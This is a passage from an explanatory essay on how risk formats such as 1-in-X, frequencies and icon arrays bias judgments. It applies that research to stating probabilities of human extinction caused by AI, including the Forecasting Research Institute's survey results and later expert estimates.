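- Some read how many people would probably become ill, but only that "several" people were exposed. They judged their risk to be higher as the number of ill people rose, which is a ratio bias.
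- The rest read both numbers, and the size of the group made no difference.

The same idea could explain the 1-in-X effect without involving emotion. The numerator in this format is always 1, so only the denominator varies between risks. If readers attend to it, they would imagine a smaller group for 1 in 200 than for 5 in 1,000, and therefore a larger risk to each person.

This explanation can fit almost any result afterwards unless researchers can say in advance which number will stand out. Bonner and Newell tried to direct attention by putting either the number of deaths or the period first, in bold and underlined, but this had no effect. Their change was mild, and only 16 students saw each version, whereas Price and Matthews left one of the numbers out altogether. Price and Matthews accept that no theory yet predicts when people will favour the numerator, the denominator or neither. Their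 explanation also does not by itself account for the jelly bean task, where players see both numbers and many still prefer 9 in 100. For that, they suggest that numerators are easier to compare than denominators when people choose between two options.

### Pictures of the whole group

If people misjudge risks because they don't see the unaffected majority, a picture can show it to them. An icon array is a grid of symbols, one for each person at risk, with the affected people marked. For a risk of 5 in 100, the grid has 100 figures, 5 dark and 95 pale. The reader can see the proportion without doing any division, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts that this will help because the harmed, the unharmed and the total appear as separate classes.

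The arrays are most useful when two groups differ in size. The drug problem from the research on numeracy compares 800 untreated patients with 100 treated patients. In arrays for this problem, one-tenth of the untreated group's grid is dark, compared with one-twentieth of the treated group's, which makes it easier to see that the drug halves the risk.

Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2010) tested problems of this kind in *Do Icon Arrays Help Reduce Denominator Neglect?* They ran one experiment in a laboratory, where each person worked with and without arrays, and another over the internet, where different people saw different versions. With numbers alone, people often paid too much attention to the number of deaths and too little to the size of the groups. Adding icon arrays to the numbers helped people judge the benefit of treatment more accurately, and older adults improved as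 much as younger ones.

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic had earlier used similar problems in national surveys in the United States and Germany. People with low numeracy had the most room to improve, and the arrays removed the error. This result is stronger evidence than a change in how worried people feel, because the problems have correct answers.

A picture can also increase denominator neglect if it shows only the people harmed. Stone and colleagues asked students at two American universities how much they would pay for a safer toothpaste. The standard brand cost $2.29. Of every 5,000 people who used it, 30 would develop serious gum disease, compared with 15 for the improved brand. The first experiment had 269 students and the second had 414. Each student saw the risks in one format.

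| Experiment | Display | People pictured | Average price offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Numbers | None | $3.39 |
| First | Asterisks | Only those harmed | $3.60 |
| First | Pie charts | Everyone at risk | $2.99 |
| Second | Numbers | None | $3.23 |
| Second | Bars | Only those harmed | $3.94 |
| Second | Stacked bars | Everyone at risk | $3.12 |

The asterisks had only a weak effect compared with numbers (*p* = 0.09), but the bars had a clear one. In both experiments, the extra willingness to pay disappeared when the picture included everyone at risk. Students who saw the whole group also thought the improved toothpaste reduced the risk less.

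A risk of 30 in 5,000 fills about two degrees of a pie chart, so students may not have been able to see how large the slice was. Stone and colleagues therefore printed the numbers on the stacked bars, which produced much the same result. They also describe an experiment by Stone and Rush on running shoes, in which pictures of the injured raised the price people would pay when the risk was 30 in 4,000 but not when it was 30 in 65. Their explanation predicts this, because leaving the uninjured out of the pictures makes little difference when nearly half of all runners are injured.

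The toothpaste experiments cannot show which display leads to the best decision, because none of these prices is the correct one. Stone and colleagues note that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. A picture of everyone at risk could encourage this by making a small but serious danger look like nothing.

The arrangement of the marked figures may matter less, although the evidence is thin. *The impact of genetic testing for Crohn's disease* compared grouped and scattered displays of the affected cases, and found no difference in how susceptible people felt. But people's ratings hardly changed with the risk itself, averaging 3.85 for a 3% risk and 4.28 for a 50% risk, a difference that was not significant. A measure this insensitive to risk is unlikely to detect the effect of moving a few symbols.

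### Current advice on formats

Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021) recommend that health communicators use one denominator for all the risks that a reader has to compare. With a common denominator, 1 in 10 and 9 in 100 become 10 in 100 and 9 in 100, and a reader who looks only at the numerators can tell which risk is larger. Their paper, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, was written for an international collaboration that sets standards for such aids. It also advises against the 1-in-X format.

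In the 1-in-X format, a larger number means a smaller risk. Grimes and Snively (1999), in *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks*, asked more than 600 women which of two risks was greater. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112, little better than guessing.

Making Numbers Meaningful, a project led by Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt University, published a series of systematic reviews of this research in 2025. The reviews support the concern about 1-in-X figures, which tend to make a chance seem larger than an equivalent rate per 100 or per 1,000. The project also separates readers' tasks, such as comparing two risks or judging how large one is, because a format that works well for one task may work badly for another. This helps explain why the evidence for icon arrays is strong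 when people compare treatments but doesn't settle how best to convey how serious a single small risk is.

A common denominator doesn't help if the writer leaves it out. The claim that the improved toothpaste "halves the risk" is true whether the risk falls from 30 in 5,000 to 15 in 5,000 or from 30 in 65 to 15 in 65. Stone and colleagues point out that the denominator cancels when one risk is divided by the other, so relative risks should affect readers in much the same way as pictures of only the people harmed.

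Bonner and Newell suggest that health campaigns could state risks in larger frames to make people more likely to act. Stone and colleagues think that hiding the denominator may be justified for dangers such as drunk driving, though they warn that it may leave people with a poorer understanding of the risk. Bonner and Newell also recognise that the method can backfire. Readers may refuse a vaccine if a leaflet emphasises the number of people who suffer side effects, even when the disease is more dangerous.

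## Stating small probabilities of AI catastrophe

Medical researchers can state a risk as a count of patients. No such count exists for human extinction caused by artificial intelligence, because it has never happened, so any probability of it is a judgment that can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The clearest evidence of this comes from a survey of 912 college graduates, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent four months estimating the chances of global disasters.

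When the survey asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute later showed the same people ten events with known odds and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first estimates were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high as these. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

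### Format or examples

The second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either change could have moved the answers. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People may have anchored on these numbers, shifting their estimates towards them. In follow-up work, the institute removed the lowest odds from the list, and several people chose the lowest that remained. Karger thinks they may have been badly miscalibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

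Percentages can act as an anchor too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* argued that a question in percent draws people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. Another commenter suggested separating the two explanations by showing one group the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group 1-in-X examples no rarer than 1 in 100. The institute would also need some people to answer twice in the same format, to learn how much estimates shift without a change of format.

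The graduates were producing numbers, whereas people in the jelly bean and mortality experiments judged numbers that researchers gave them, so the result is not a ratio bias. The two tasks may still be related. If "1 in 1,000" feels larger than "0.1%", a person who wants to express a very faint possibility will choose a bigger X. But the known effects of format on readers are moderate, and seem too small to produce a 600,000-fold gap. A simpler possibility is that people have little feeling for large denominators. Someone might write either "1 in 30,000" or "1 in 30 million" to mean "almost impossible", even though the two differ by three zeros.

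Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 he gave as correct. This is only one person's answer to one question, and deaths from stings have a known rate. AI extinction has no such rate, so we can't tell from the survey which of the two medians is closer to the truth.

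There is reason to distrust a very small risk estimate because, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues, a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 30 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the risk is 1% if it is wrong. That possibility alone contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original figure. Anyone who believes the risk is 1 in 30 million must therefore be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning.

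### Whether experts are less affected

An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that nobody knew how much smaller the effect was. Experts could be far less affected than the public and still give answers thousands of times lower in the 1-in-X format. In 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not yet repeated the test with experts or superforecasters.

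The wording of a question can affect even AI experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event had a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, yet the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. The survey did not compare percentages with odds, so it shows only that experts can be inconsistent.

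*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) proposes testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the answer. It also suggests asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (say, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then for a narrower estimate.

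At the time of the 2024 interview, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on the subject. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up. In 2025, the institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work.

### One estimate in several formats

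By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The same probability looks quite different in other formats:

| Format | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.38% |
| Frequency out of 10,000 | 38 in 10,000 |
| Frequency out of a million | 3,800 in 1,000,000 |
| 1-in-X | About 1 in 263 |

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Large numerators and the 1-in-X format can each make a risk seem greater, so it is hard to predict whether 38 in 10,000 or 1 in 263 would worry readers more. "1 in 263" also looks more precise than a median of guesses can be.

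The difference between two groups' estimates can also seem larger or smaller depending on whether it is stated in percentage points or as a ratio. At the start of the tournament, AI experts put the risk of AI extinction at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had more than halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. A writer could honestly report either substantial agreement or persistent disagreement.

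### Extinction has no population of cases

When a doctor says that 38 in 10,000 patients will suffer a complication, the denominator is a group of patients. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, recommend such frequency statements because single-event probabilities often confuse people. But human extinction from AI will happen once or not at all, and there is no group of similar worlds in which to count it.

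A reader who sees "38 in 10,000" may assume that the 10,000 are people, which makes extinction sound like a disaster that 9,962 of every 10,000 people survive. Multiplying 0.38% by the world's population of about 8 billion makes the same mistake. The result is roughly 30 million deaths, which nobody in the tournament was predicting.

The 30 million is an expected value, the average of the possible death tolls weighted by their probabilities. In 10,000 imagined futures, AI kills all 8 billion people in 38 and causes no extinction in the other 9,962. If we ignore deaths from lesser AI disasters, the average is 38 × 8 billion ÷ 10,000, or 30.4 million, although no single future has that death toll.

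Ordinary risks behave differently because they affect people more or less independently. If each of 8 billion people faced an independent 0.38% chance of dying, the death toll would also average 30.4 million, and 95% of the time it would fall within about 11,000 of that, so a count of people would be a good forecast. An economist comparing safety programmes might use the expected value for either kind of risk, but a reader needs to know that one kind kills a fairly predictable number of people and the other kills everyone or no one.

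An icon array for a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI must show possible futures, with 38 of 10,000 symbols marked. A grid of 100 would be too coarse, since 0.38% of it is less than half a symbol. The larger grid could still mislead readers who took the futures for observed cases. The marked symbols represent a degree of belief. The forecaster thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing a red bean from a bowl in which 38 of 10,000 beans are red.

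The definition of the event also matters. Vasco Grilo, another reader who commented on the institute's plans, noted that the tournament counted a fall in the population to 5,000 as extinction, a loss of more than 99.9999% of humanity. He suspected that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%, which he thought much more likely. If so, they were counting futures in the numerator that did not meet the tournament's definition.

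### The period as a denominator

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century (1 − (1 − 0.001)^100), though the annual figure sounds negligible. The total is below 10% because humanity can go extinct only once. Similarly, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.005% a year, or 1 in 20,000. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts in this way and gives a geometric mean of about 0.0055% for annual AI extinction risk, excluding forecasts of exactly zero.

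These conversions assume that the risk is the same every year. That is reasonable for lightning but doubtful for AI, where much of the danger could fall in the few years after developers build a particular kind of system. A 10% risk over the next decade would become 65% over a century if it continued at the same rate. Someone who expects one dangerous decade followed by safety would accept the first figure but reject the second.

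A later project by the institute shows how much the period covered by a question can matter. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the concerned group put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the human population falling by at least half, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. At a constant rate, 0.1% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years. The sceptics must therefore have thought that the risk would rise later, that the other bad outcomes were much more likely than extinction, or both.

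### Estimates since the tournament

The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many later estimates are not small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by prominent individuals, from less than 0.01% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

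The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a lower mean estimate from users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, which in March 2026 was 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

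*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction.

| Source of estimate | Probability | Event | Period |
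|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated |
| Metaculus, 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 |

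*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models and found a median estimate of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts' estimates vary much more. But the models learned from human writing, including much of the same debate about AI risk, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

Some surveys don't let people state very small probabilities. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The lowest option on the form was "under 5%", which the analysis treated as 2.5%. Someone who put the probability at 1 in 30 million would therefore have been counted as giving an estimate 750,000 times higher. This hardly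 affected the medians in this worried audience, but the same form could seriously distort a sceptical audience's average.

Estimates of 5% or 10% are easy to read as percentages because they have no decimals or long strings of zeros. They are also closer than 0.38% to the chances in most ratio-bias experiments, which were around one in ten. But they still omit the time period and leave the event vague, and readers can still disagree about whether 10% is a lot.

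### How the same number can alarm or reassure

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. It then gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The probability is the same, but the comparison leads readers to apply the standards they have for aircraft, where a risk of that size would be intolerable. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, said in a CNN interview quoted in the article that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". The aircraft comparison conveys the size of the stakes well but loses this uncertainty, because people expect an engineer's failure rate to be based on tests.

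Alarm here may mean that a reader understands the estimate better, if they had passed over "10%" as a small number until the comparison made them notice that it referred to everyone's death. As an example of how small 10% can sound, Karger describes a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and suggested about 15%.

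The superforecasters' much lower figure, 0.38% by 2100, can sound frightening or trivial depending on how it is stated. A campaigner could frighten people by citing 30 million expected deaths, or by saying that AI extinction is over 1,000 times as likely as a person's death by lightning. A company could calm them by quoting a risk of 0.005% a year, or a 99.62% chance that AI will not cause extinction this century. All four statements follow from the same figure if the yearly risk is constant. The frightening ones leave out the much larger chance that extinction does not happen, and the calming ones make it easy to forget how much would be lost if it did.

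### A clear number can still be wrong

Better formats, such as icon arrays, help readers understand what a forecaster believes, but they can't make the belief more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, examined the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had been settled. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

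An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise does not show that a forecaster is unreliable. The wider pattern is more worrying, because across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

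The 0.38% estimate is not necessarily too low. Across all settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. Their 2% estimate for extinction caused by AI fell between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates, but that is little reason to trust it.

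### Tested advice and borrowed advice

Little of the advice on stating risks has been tested on AI catastrophe. The public survey does support one recommendation, which is that researchers should ask about very small probabilities in more than one format and publish the answers to each. If the results differ by a factor of 600,000, an average would hide that difference, which is the most important finding.

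For policymakers, the best-supported advice is to use numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people on the kind of scale organisations use to assign numerical ranges to words such as "unlikely". People interpreted probabilities more consistently with the scale, and distinguished low from high ones better, when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. The experiment did not compare percentages with frequencies. The nearest evidence on that from professional decision-makers is Slovic's study of clinicians, who were more reluctant to discharge a patient when they read the risk as a frequency rather than a percentage. Officials reading about AI might react in the same way, but the clinicians could think of the patient as one of a group of similar patients, and there is no such group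 of cases for AI extinction.

Policymakers may also need more than a probability to act on. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that officials find it hard to rely on a number from an anonymous crowd, and easier to use analysts' accounts of the mechanisms behind a risk. This was his impression of how governments work, not an experimental finding.

The remaining advice comes mostly from medicine. Using the same denominator for every risk in a comparison should work well for AI risk too, because it only saves readers some arithmetic. Giving both a percentage and a frequency, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests, also seems sensible if the writer says what the frequency counts. For the superforecasters' estimate, that might read: "In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. That is like saying it happens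 in 38 of 10,000 possible futures." Nobody has yet tested whether readers understand "possible futures" better than a percentage alone, or whether they still misread the frequency as a number of people.
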